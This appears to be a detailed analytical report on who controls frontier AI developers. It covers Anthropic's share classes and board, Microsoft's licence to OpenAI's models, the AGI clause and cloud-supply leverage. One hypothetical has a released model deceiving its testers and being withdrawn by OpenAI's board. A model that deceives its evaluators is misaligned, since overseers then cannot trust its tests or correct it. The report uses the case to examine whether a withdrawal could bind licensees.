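The founders' Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the LLC for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. Class A would then hold all of the general vote. The fund with 10% of Class A would have 10% of the vote on three directors, and a group of large funds could realistically choose all three.

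Once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, and each director will serve a three-year term. If the three seats fell into different groups, a buyer who wanted all of them would need to win at three annual meetings. Companies once widely used such staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since dropped them because they make directors less responsive to shareholders.

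The Trust would still elect the other four directors, since Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that point. It would no longer share the choice of directors with people who had spent years building the company, and the trustees' lack of technical experience would matter more.

The 2024 criticism could also become relevant again. Without Class F, outside investors could hold most of the general vote, and they would gain more of it each time Amazon or Google sold Class N shares to a fund. If a supermajority of those votes could override the trustees, investors would have a way to control the whole board that they don't have today. No founder could block them with a single share, though they would need far more agreement among themselves than an ordinary election requires.

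## What Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models allows

The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic have authority only over their own companies. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032, and a licensee doesn't need the developer's board to approve each use. OpenAI and Microsoft have published short summaries of the licence but not the contract, so some of the terms that matter most for AGI are not public.

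### What a model licence can cover

A licence to a model and the related intellectual property (IP) can be narrow or very broad. The narrowest kind covers use through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers.

| What the licensee gets | What it can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Use through an API | Build products on the model's answers | Monitor requests, change the model or cut off access |
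| A copy of the weights | Run the model on its own computers | Sue if the licensee breaks the terms |
| The right to modify the model | Train it further for new tasks, or weaken its refusals | Limit the permitted changes by contract |
| The right to train other models | Use the model's answers or weights to make a new one | Limit the new model by contract |
| Research methods | Build a comparable model from scratch | Keep later discoveries secret, if the contract allows |

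The right to modify matters for safety because much of a model's caution comes from training, and further training can weaken that caution, even by accident.

The benefits of the last two rights can outlast the licence. Distillation, which means training a new model on an older model's answers, gives a company weights of its own. Engineers who have learned how a rival trains its models will still know this after the contract expires, although they may no longer be allowed to use it.

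Licences also differ in whether they are exclusive. An exclusive licence prevents the owner from licensing the same technology to anyone else, and the strictest form also prevents the owner from using it in the licensed way. A non-exclusive licence has neither restriction. A licensee that loses exclusivity faces more competition, but it can still do everything with the model that it could before.

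### An exclusive licence with exceptions

Microsoft's first licence, in September 2020, covered GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" the model. But OpenAI (2020) wrote only that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products, and that other developers would keep their access through OpenAI's API. Both descriptions can be accurate if Microsoft alone received rights to the model itself and everyone else could only send it requests.

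Microsoft's rights later grew to cover much more of OpenAI's technology. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's merger regulator, examined them for its March 2025 decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*. The published version omits some details at the companies' request. The CMA did disclose that both companies could independently sell products based on OpenAI's IP, subject to several restrictions, and that each paid the other a share of the resulting revenue. Macfarlanes, a law firm, describes the licence as exclusive with some exceptions. The exclusivity kept other companies, such as Amazon, from getting the same rights, but OpenAI could still use its own models.

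*Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models, but it therefore depended on OpenAI to make the most advanced ones.

### The October 2025 terms

The agreement that accompanied OpenAI's restructuring removed that restriction. It also divided OpenAI's IP into categories with different expiry dates, which OpenAI (2025) summarised the same day.

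Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032 and include models developed after OpenAI reaches AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI has not explained what the guardrails are, who decides whether they are appropriate, or what happens if the two companies disagree. Neither company has disclosed any other safety limit on Microsoft's use of post-AGI models. Microsoft's rights were to stay exclusive until AGI, though OpenAI gained permission to develop some products with other companies and to publish the weights of models that met certain capability criteria.

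Microsoft's rights to research IP, which OpenAI defines as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", expire earlier. They last through 2030 or until a panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.

The definition of research IP excludes model architecture, weights, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and data centre technology. This exclusion favours Microsoft, because its rights to research IP expire early, while OpenAI says that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". This is the best public evidence that Microsoft has rights to the weights of OpenAI's models and not just to an API. Both companies agreed the wording, which makes it better evidence than Satya Nadella's claim in 2023 that Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI.

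Models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research count as research IP. That could matter a great deal for AGI, because a developer might use its most capable system internally for a long time before selling it, or never sell it. Suppose OpenAI finished such a model in 2031. Microsoft would have no right to it if OpenAI kept it for its own researchers, but Microsoft's licence would cover it through 2032 if OpenAI put it on sale, so OpenAI's choice would determine Microsoft's access. A model that OpenAI meant to use internally for six months and then sell would be harder to classify.

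OpenAI also excluded its consumer hardware from the licence. The exclusion protects OpenAI's plans to sell devices but does little to limit Microsoft's access to AGI.

### The limit on Microsoft's own AGI work

Since October 2025 Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone has declared AGI, its models are subject to "compute thresholds". OpenAI describes these as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time. It has not published the thresholds' values or made clear whether they apply to the size of the computer or to the total amount of calculation.

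Any fixed threshold would become more restrictive as training runs grew. If it were ten times the largest run of October 2025 and the largest runs grew fourfold a year, they would reach it after about 20 months, in mid-2027. Until then, the threshold would not restrict Microsoft. After that, Microsoft would have to train smaller models than its rivals or do without OpenAI's IP. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, so Microsoft could still make better models below the threshold each year.

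A threshold of this kind is also hard to enforce. OpenAI could probably tell if Microsoft started a training run from OpenAI's weights, but it would find it much harder to show that an engineer who had read its confidential methods used one of them in a new design. The published wording also applies the limit only before AGI is declared, so Microsoft would apparently face no limit on compute after that.

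### What the April 2026 amendment changed

Six months later, Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive (OpenAI, 2026). Quartz (2026) linked the change to a dispute over OpenAI's $50 billion cloud deal with Amazon. Microsoft had reportedly considered suing both companies over the deal.

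| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licensed through 2032 | Kept |
| Exclusivity | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's revenue share payments to OpenAI | Required | Ended |
| Models developed after AGI | Included, with safety guardrails | No mention |
| Research IP | Licensed through 2030 or until verified AGI | No mention |
| Consumer hardware | Excluded | No mention |
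| Microsoft's own AGI work | Allowed | No mention |
| Compute thresholds | Apply if Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP | No mention |

An amendment normally changes only the terms it names, so the other terms probably still apply. But the companies described this amendment as a simplification and published only a summary of it. The research IP and compute terms are the least certain to still apply, because both depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The amendment removed that condition from OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and the companies may have removed it elsewhere without announcing it.

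Microsoft remains free to build its own models, and in June 2026 it presented one called MAI-Thinking-1. In Microsoft's blind tests, people preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on coding, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026). Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026) credits the rewritten deal with freeing Microsoft to compete directly with OpenAI. Microsoft therefore has a capable model that OpenAI's board can't withdraw.

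Microsoft lost a commercial advantage when its licence stopped being exclusive, but OpenAI didn't gain more control over its models and may end up with less. OpenAI can now grant similar licences to other companies, and if it wanted to stop a model from being used, it would have to persuade every company that had received the weights, as well as Microsoft. OpenAI hasn't announced any such licence. Selling its models through Amazon's cloud is different, since Amazon can run a model for customers without having the right to build on it.

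The amendment also lets Microsoft keep everything it earns from OpenAI's models, whereas it used to pay OpenAI a share. Microsoft therefore has more to lose if OpenAI withdraws a model.

Neither company has explained what happens at the end of 2032. Microsoft might have to delete the weights it has, or it might only stop receiving new ones. It isn't clear whether Microsoft could keep using models it had trained with OpenAI's technology before then.

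### What Amazon and Google get from Anthropic

Amazon and Google have put more money into Anthropic than Microsoft had put into OpenAI by 2024, but no public document gives them comparable rights. They mainly resell Claude. Developers can use it through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, according to the research firm Sacra. Anthropic reported that more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Bedrock by April 2026. Amazon's customers also gained the ability to fine-tune Claude (train it further on their own data) on Bedrock, as *AI Power Couple Recommits* noted when Amazon increased its investment in 2024. They can do this without receiving the model's weights.

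Microsoft's licence might allow it to use OpenAI's weights in a competing product. Amazon has Claude's weights physically on its premises, because Anthropic trains and runs the model on more than a million of Amazon's chips, but this access doesn't give Amazon the right to use them. If Amazon copied the weights to build a rival to Claude, Anthropic could take it to court.

Anthropic's stock market filing is the best place to look for a hidden licence. Rijo reviewed all 33 exhibits, including five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom, and doesn't describe any of them as a model licence. One could still exist, because Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial agreements and securities rules don't require a company to file every ordinary business contract. The FTC also found access to core technology in more than one of the three partnerships it studied,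 so Amazon or Google apparently had some access in 2024.

Other evidence suggests that any such access is limited. Anthropic has to notify its trustees before it transfers a sufficiently capable model, a rule that would make little sense if its investors received every model automatically. When the CMA reviewed Google's partnership with Anthropic, it noted in particular that the agreements for computing power and distribution were non-exclusive. It found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy, according to Weil, another law firm.

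Anthropic probably got better terms because two cloud companies were competing for its business and Google already had strong models. Amazon and Google have more leverage as sellers of Claude, because the cloud marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue has roughly quadrupled from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). But they would have to stop selling any model that Anthropic withdrew, unless an unpublished contract lets them continue.

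### Hiring the team as well

A licence is worth much more to a company that also employs the people who built the model. In March 2024 Microsoft took a non-exclusive licence to the IP of Inflection AI, a PBC that made a chatbot called Pi, and hired almost all of its team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. The licence gave Microsoft access to Inflection's model and its methods for developing chatbots, according to ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff*. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* valued the deal at $650 million.

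Microsoft didn't buy Inflection, which continued as a separate company with new managers. Inflection's directors had the power, as a PBC board, to reject a takeover, but Microsoft never needed to make a bid. The directors had to approve the licence, but they couldn't make anyone stay, because Inflection was based in California, which generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If the directors had refused the licence and the staff had left anyway, Inflection would have owned a model and had almost nobody to improve it.

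The CMA treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger for legal purposes. TechRepublic's *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI's Partnership a Merger* reported the CMA's reasoning that AI technology "can quickly become obsolete without ongoing development", so hiring a team with the right knowledge may count as a merger even if the buyer acquires nothing else. In September 2024 the CMA cleared the deal because it didn't expect a substantial loss of competition. Its review was about competition, so it had no reason to consider what happened to Inflection's public benefit.

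Amazon made a similar deal with the start-up Adept in the same year. It hired Adept's chief executive and key employees and licensed the start-up's AI systems and datasets, ABC News reports.

Microsoft could not easily hire away OpenAI's staff today the way it did Inflection's. OpenAI has far more employees than Inflection had, and many own shares they hope to sell after a stock market listing. But Microsoft did offer OpenAI's staff jobs when they threatened to leave in November 2023. It wouldn't need to hire everyone, since a few dozen people may know most of what matters about training a frontier model.

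The research IP licence makes hiring OpenAI's researchers more useful to Microsoft. Normally, people who change jobs can't lawfully bring their old employer's trade secrets with them, even in California. But if Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's confidential methods, it may be free to let former OpenAI researchers use them in their new jobs. As long as the licence lasts, Microsoft has an advantage that Google or Meta wouldn't have if they hired the same researchers.

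Suleyman now runs Microsoft AI, the division that makes the MAI models. The Inflection deal therefore helped Microsoft become a competitor of OpenAI as well as its licensee.

### If OpenAI's board withdrew a model

Suppose OpenAI releases a model in early 2028. Three months later its safety committee finds that the model deceived its testers, and the board withdraws it. OpenAI can switch off its own service the same day. Microsoft's licence still has more than four years to run, and neither company has disclosed any right for OpenAI to recall a model. On the published terms, Microsoft's position on the four decisions would be as follows:

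- **Build:** Microsoft could train a successor without asking OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's IP, the compute threshold would apply until AGI was declared, assuming that term survived the 2026 amendment.
- **Release:** Microsoft could keep the model in its own products unless an unpublished term forbids it. It could not make OpenAI restore its own service.
- **Copy:** Microsoft could keep the weights it had already received. If OpenAI hadn't delivered them yet, the companies might argue over whether it still had to.
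- **Stop:** The board's order would apply only to OpenAI. To shut down Microsoft's copies, OpenAI would need Microsoft's agreement or a court order.

The safety guardrails give OpenAI its best chance of getting a court order. A judge could order a halt within days if the contract requires Microsoft to follow OpenAI's safety decisions, but if it requires only that Microsoft run reasonable tests of its own, Microsoft could present its results and continue. The guardrails might not apply at all to a model that fell short of AGI, since OpenAI mentioned them only in connection with post-AGI models.

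Microsoft would have good reasons to stop anyway. Few customers would want a model that its own developer had called dangerous, and Microsoft would risk large lawsuits if the model hurt someone. It would probably take the model out of its public products, at least for a while. It would have less reason to stop using the model internally, for example to write code or run experiments, because that would carry less legal risk and attract less attention. Microsoft's engineers might also believe that OpenAI's committee had made a mistake.

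The CMA's point about obsolescence is somewhat reassuring, because without OpenAI's help a withdrawn model would soon fall behind newer ones, and Microsoft would have less and less reason to keep it. But this is less true of a model that can do AI research, because Microsoft could use it to develop a successor. An AGI could presumably do that, so the licence would matter most when a halt was most important.

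OpenAI's board would have more control if it acted before the release. It could classify the model as internal, and Microsoft's rights to it would then end by 2030. Those rights would still be in force in 2028, however, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether they would allow Microsoft to sell the model or only to study it.

Until the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from all later models by declaring that the company had reached AGI.

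## The AGI clause and its removal

The AGI clause was a set of terms that would end some of Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's technology or revenue once OpenAI reached AGI. It was meant to keep investors from gaining access to the most powerful systems. The profit cap separately limited how much money Microsoft could take out of OpenAI.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a hypothetical that the columnist Matt Levine wrote in 2023, in which OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return, parts ways with them and goes back to working for humanity. The profit cap and the AGI clause together made this outcome legally possible.

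### From a capability test to a profit test

When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The contract behind that announcement became public only as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable ...", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*.

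OpenAI's charter uses almost the same words but refers to "systems" in the plural. A collection of specialised systems could perhaps count as AGI under the charter, whereas the contract seems to require one system that can do most of the work.

OpenAI's board had the authority to decide whether AGI had been reached. Musk's 2024 complaint, republished by HackerNoon (2024), quotes OpenAI's website as saying that AGI "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Piedmont Exedra (2026), reporting on Satya Nadella's testimony, also describes the first agreements as giving Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI.

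Accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost. Willison describes the clause as voiding Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, while GeekWire describes it as cutting Microsoft off from future models. The website's wording fits GeekWire's version better, so Microsoft would probably have kept the models it already had and lost the AGI system and its successors.

The 2019 definition doesn't specify whether the system has to beat an average worker or an expert, or how to measure "most" work. Suppose that work done on a computer made up 45% of jobs but 60% of wages. A system that outperformed people at all of it, but couldn't do physical work, would be AGI if the board counted wages but not if it counted jobs.

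The 2023 agreement reportedly replaced this with a financial test. According to a December 2024 press report that Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that Microsoft and the other early investors could claim. Documents that OpenAI gave to investors put those profits at about $100 billion.

Profits are easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but they are a poor guide to how powerful a system is. A very popular chatbot could pass this test without being able to do most jobs, while a system that could design weapons could fail it and stay within Microsoft's licence because few customers would pay for it. The test also protected Microsoft, which couldn't lose access until OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay it in full.

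The threshold may also have been rising, because Microsoft's maximum return was due to grow by 20% a year from 2025. If the whole $100 billion grew at that rate, it would reach about $173 billion after three increases. OpenAI could still have used forecasts to argue that it had met the threshold, because the test referred to the *ability* to generate profits.

### An expert panel with less to decide

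Under the October 2025 agreement, as OpenAI summarizes it, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the declaration. GeekWire instead describes the panel as making the declaration itself. Under OpenAI's wording, Microsoft couldn't ask the panel to examine a system that OpenAI preferred not to call AGI.

The companies didn't announce who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. They also didn't publish a definition of AGI, and Sam Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they did not share one.

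The panel also had less power over Microsoft's access than OpenAI's board once had. Microsoft's licence now covered models developed after AGI, so the board could no longer withhold a system from Microsoft by declaring it AGI. AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, and the panel's verification of AGI would end the company's access to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

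OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement in February 2026, on the day OpenAI announced Amazon's investment, that this share includes revenue from OpenAI's deals with other cloud companies.

The same statement, published by OpenAI (2026), includes the words "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". The contract therefore still defined AGI, but the companies did not publish the definition. That definition is very unlikely to have been the 2023 test as reported, because that test depended on the maximum early investors could earn, and the restructuring had removed that limit. The companies might have kept $100 billion as a fixed figure, returned to the 2019 wording or written something new.

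Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI announced that its payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The companies did not disclose the cap, but Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) put it at $38 billion, citing a person with knowledge of the arrangement. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue. The Information reported that OpenAI might otherwise have paid as much as $135 billion through 2030, so the cap could save it $97 billion.

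Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was gone. They were right about the revenue share and about exclusivity, which ended altogether. It is less certain that the clause no longer applies to Microsoft's access to research methods, because the announcement didn't mention that access.

| Version | Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | What Microsoft loses at AGI | What Microsoft keeps |
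|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | OpenAI's board | Rights to AGI and later systems | Its licence to pre-AGI technology; its capped profits |
| 2023 agreement (test reported, not published) | OpenAI's board, using a test of about $100 billion in profits | The same | The same |
| October 2025 agreement | OpenAI declares; an expert panel verifies | Research methods, the revenue share and exclusivity | Models and products through 2032; its shares |
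| February 2026 statement | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| April 2026 amendment | Not stated; payments no longer depend on it | Possibly research methods | A non-exclusive licence through 2032; the revenue share through 2030, up to the cap; its shares |

### If OpenAI announced AGI and Microsoft disagreed

Suppose OpenAI finishes a system that does nearly all office work better than people but can't do physical work. It is expensive to run and has earned very little so far. OpenAI announces that the system is AGI, and Microsoft disputes this.

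Under the 2019 contract, the board's decision would have excluded the new system from Microsoft's licence. Microsoft could have sued, arguing that physical work counts. The judge would have had to decide either what "most economically valuable work" means or whether the board had reached its view honestly and reasonably. OpenAI would have had a decent chance of winning, and it could have withheld the system from Microsoft's products in the meantime unless the judge ordered otherwise.

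The 2023 test would have favoured Microsoft because OpenAI would have needed to show that a system with high costs and few sales could generate about $100 billion in profits. If the judge wanted a sales record instead of a forecast, OpenAI would have had to sell the system for years before it could cut Microsoft off. Microsoft would have been entitled to use the system during those years, which the clause was supposed to prevent.

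Under the October 2025 terms, which the February statement did not change, the dispute would go to the panel. If the panel agreed with OpenAI, the revenue share would end, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its access to new research methods but would still have the model. If the panel disagreed, the revenue share would continue.

An AGI declaration that the panel rejected might even have helped Microsoft. In the published summary, the revenue share lasts until the panel *verifies* AGI, but the compute thresholds on Microsoft's own AGI work apply only until AGI is *declared*. If the contract uses the same wording, a rejected declaration would have freed Microsoft from the thresholds while OpenAI kept paying the revenue share. The full contract may well deal with this.

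Since April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft have had much less reason to argue about whether OpenAI has achieved AGI. If OpenAI announced that it had, Microsoft could reject the claim and continue using the model and collecting its 20% revenue share. The companies might still need to settle the question if Microsoft's access to research methods depends on the answer.

### Reasons to declare AGI early, late or never

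Before October 2025, OpenAI could have escaped its dependence on Microsoft by declaring AGI early. Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* mentions claims that OpenAI planned to do this by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. The claims are second-hand, and the declaration would have been hard to justify under the 2019 definition because programming is a small part of all paid work.

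Under the October 2025 terms, what OpenAI stood to gain from reaching AGI changed from independence to money. If OpenAI would have owed Microsoft $135 billion through 2030, the payments would have averaged roughly $27 billion a year, with larger payments in later years as revenue grew. Having the panel verify AGI a year sooner could therefore have saved OpenAI tens of billions of dollars. An outside panel was a sensible precaution with that much at stake, but its independence would have depended on who chose and paid the experts, which the companies never explained.

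OpenAI also had a strong reason to delay declaring AGI. According to Piedmont Exedra, Nadella testified that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. After a declaration, further investment would not have bought Microsoft access to anything better. The more OpenAI needed Microsoft's money, the harder it was for the board to use the clause.

Microsoft stood to gain if AGI was declared late or never, and if the definition was hard to meet. Nadella was publicly dismissive of companies that declare their own AGI milestones, according to The Decoder. His view suited Microsoft's financial interests, though he may have held it simply because he thought such declarations were silly.

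Altman's language varied more. In January 2025 he wrote that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". *OpenAI has an AGI problem* quotes this line when describing AI developers shifting the goalposts. By August he was calling AGI "not a super useful term". He and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have since set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and plan to "define what that means" when they get there.

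The Decoder points out that such an automated researcher might not count as AGI by OpenAI's own standards. Research is only a small part of economically valuable work, so a system could excel at it and still not meet the 2019 definition. But a safeguard may most need to cover a system that can design its own successors. Under a narrow definition, Microsoft could have received such a system before the clause took effect.

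### Does Amazon's money depend on AGI?

In February 2026, while Amazon was still negotiating its investment in OpenAI, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of the money would depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or going public. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks.

The final documents neither confirm nor rule out a link between AGI and Amazon's $35 billion payment. Amazon announced only that it would pay "when certain conditions are met". According to GeekWire, Amazon's securities filing refers to a milestone that could require payment on five business days' notice, but the description of the milestone is redacted. GeekWire treats the link to AGI as speculation. The milestone could as easily be a revenue figure or the performance of a model on Amazon's chips.

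Microsoft stood to lose rights when OpenAI reached AGI. If reaching AGI would instead require Amazon to pay OpenAI $35 billion, OpenAI would again have a reason to declare it early, unless someone else has to confirm it. The question may never arise, because going public would reportedly also trigger the payment and OpenAI is working towards a listing.

There is less reason to suspect an AGI condition elsewhere. Reuters describes SoftBank's and Nvidia's $30 billion investments as payable in three instalments, and Google's later payments to Anthropic reportedly depend on revenue.

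### Did removing the clause weaken a real safeguard?

The clause was unusual because it tied an investor's access to a system's capability, whereas limits on votes or profits apply equally to a chatbot and to AGI. Under the early agreements, Microsoft would have needed a new deal to use an AGI system, and OpenAI's board could have refused or insisted on safety conditions. Microsoft now has the right to such a system through 2032, subject to safety guardrails that the companies haven't defined.

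The danger was more that OpenAI would use the clause too early, for commercial reasons, than that it would be afraid to use it at all. Employees and most investors other than Microsoft would have gained from cutting Microsoft off, because OpenAI could have kept more of the profits from AGI. Unusually, the financial interests of most shareholders were aligned with the mission. This makes Altman's reinstatement in 2023 weaker evidence than it seems that the board would never have dared to use the clause. Investors and staff forced the board to take him back, and Microsoft was a much more powerful opponent than a handful of directors, but in 2023 nearly everyone with money in OpenAI wanted the same outcome.

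The definition is a more serious problem. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified kind of disaster occurs. Early versions were opaque. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their agreement covered, and the industry has since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe. A five-year lawsuit over AGI would be of little use, since the system in dispute would be obsolete long before the judgment.

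That is a reason to improve the trigger, but not necessarily to remove it. OpenAI and Microsoft could have agreed on specific tests, such as whether a model can carry out a fixed share of OpenAI's research without help, and updated them every year, with an outside panel to settle disagreements. But whoever writes the tests has an interest in the results. The reported profit test, for example, was fairly concrete, but it mostly protected Microsoft's return.

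Even with a perfect definition of AGI, the clause alone would not have stopped Microsoft from using OpenAI's work to build its own. The early agreements gave Microsoft a licence to OpenAI's technology up to AGI, and from 2023 Microsoft could place its own engineers inside the company. After OpenAI declared AGI, Microsoft would still have had the last model before AGI and people who knew how OpenAI had built it. The clause therefore depended on a separate promise by Microsoft not to use OpenAI's research to develop AGI. OpenAI gave up both the clause and the promise in October 2025.

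The October 2025 agreement therefore did much more to determine who can obtain an AGI system than the April 2026 amendment did, though commentators treated the amendment as the clause's end. By April, Microsoft already had rights to post-AGI models. The amendment mainly settled who would be paid, for how long and up to what limit.

Everyone else is not clearly worse off. The old clause would have left AGI with OpenAI alone, and people who worry about one company holding that much power may prefer that Microsoft have it too. But a decision to stop would then have to bind both companies. The amendment also made much less money depend on the word "AGI", so OpenAI has less reason to exaggerate what its systems can do. But the companies may no longer have any use for the panel, which was the only outside body with a contractual role in checking a claim to have reached AGI.

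The clause also applied only to Microsoft's rights in the technology. For most of the time it was in force, OpenAI had agreed to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider, so if the board had cut Microsoft off from AGI, OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft to run the system.

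## How supplying computing power gives investors leverage

OpenAI would have depended on Microsoft's data centres even if Microsoft had owned none of its shares. A shareholder who dislikes a developer's plans can sell, or vote against the directors at the next annual meeting. A supplier can act much sooner, because a model needs computing power whenever it is training or answering users. If chips arrive three months late, the next model will probably be late too, and damages awarded by a court years later won't make up for the lost time.

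An investor that is also a supplier can use several kinds of contract term:

- Under an exclusivity clause, the developer can buy from or sell through only one cloud company, and needs its permission for any exception.
- A right of first refusal lets the developer look for other offers, but the supplier can match any of them and take the contract. Rivals then have less reason to prepare a serious offer.
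- A payment schedule can oblige the developer to pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the chips.
- Default remedies set out what the supplier can do about a missed payment, such as charging more interest, stopping the service or taking back leased chips.
- Milestone financing is promised money that the investor pays only when the developer meets set conditions.

Exclusivity and first-refusal terms limit a developer's choice of suppliers, while the other terms affect how easily it can refuse an investor's requests. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but each has a supply contract with it worth more than $100 billion, and each has promised it funding subject to conditions.

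### From Azure alone to any cloud

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when it first invested in 2019. OpenAI trained its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and sold access to them there. OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission to use other companies' data centres, and Microsoft also needed Azure's machines for its own products.

By January 2025, OpenAI's plans had outgrown this arrangement. That month it announced Stargate, a project with SoftBank, the software company Oracle and others to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. Microsoft said the same day that it had exchanged its exclusivity over new capacity for a right of first refusal, and that it had approved OpenAI's plans to build more capacity, mainly for research and training.

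Microsoft's right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power lasted nine months. It ended with the October 2025 agreement, in which OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to a securities filing (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft kept one restriction on sales, which required any product that OpenAI developed with another company and offered through an API to run on Azure.

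The April 2026 amendment removed this last restriction, and OpenAI can now sell all its products on any cloud. But Azure remains its main cloud, and OpenAI agreed to ship its products there first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, that wording lets Microsoft keep its priority even when it can't yet run a product, as long as it decides to try. The published summary gives no deadline for Microsoft to get ready, so a launch on Amazon's cloud could be delayed.

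| From | Where OpenAI could get new computing power | Where it could sell its models |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Azure, unless Microsoft agreed to an exception | Its API ran only on Azure |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined the work first | Its API ran only on Azure |
| October 2025 | Anywhere, after promising Azure another $250 billion | API products made with other companies only on Azure; other products anywhere |
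| April 2026 | Anywhere | Anywhere, but first on Azure |

OpenAI gradually gained the freedom to choose its computing suppliers, but it also committed to spend $250 billion with Microsoft. According to CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, that commitment still stands now that OpenAI can use Amazon. OpenAI can give new work to any supplier, but it can't withdraw the commitment, and neither company has announced how many years OpenAI has to spend the money.

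In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including revenue-sharing payments. At that rate, OpenAI would need more than ten years to spend $250 billion on Azure, even if all of that revenue came from Azure. The year's revenue was about twice the $11.9 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI so far, out of $13 billion committed. Not all of this revenue is profit, because Microsoft has to pay for the data centres, but the figure bears out Amy Hood's 2019 prediction that cloud sales would matter more to Microsoft than a capped return.

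OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, about a quarter of the year's revenue. This may just be the normal delay between billing and payment. Still, a company several months behind on paying a supplier is in a weaker position to argue with it.

### Amazon's $50 billion and Microsoft's objection

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a wider deal on chips, computing capacity and cloud services. It paid $15 billion at first and made the other $35 billion conditional. In exchange, its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), became the only outside cloud provider for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд*, an article on a Russian technology site.

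Microsoft still had its own exclusive rights and reportedly considered suing. If it had won an injunction, OpenAI could have lost a sales channel and perhaps the rest of Amazon's money. Microsoft and OpenAI settled the matter in April by rewriting their agreement.

Amazon then paid the $35 billion in full, although neither of its conditions, a stock market listing or a major technical breakthrough, had been met, according to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, which draws on the Financial Times. People familiar with the deal said that Amazon agreed to pay everything only after OpenAI had renegotiated with Microsoft. Amazon's quarterly filing, summarised in 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, is consistent with this. Amazon paid $13.7 billion between April and June and the last $21.3 billion in July.

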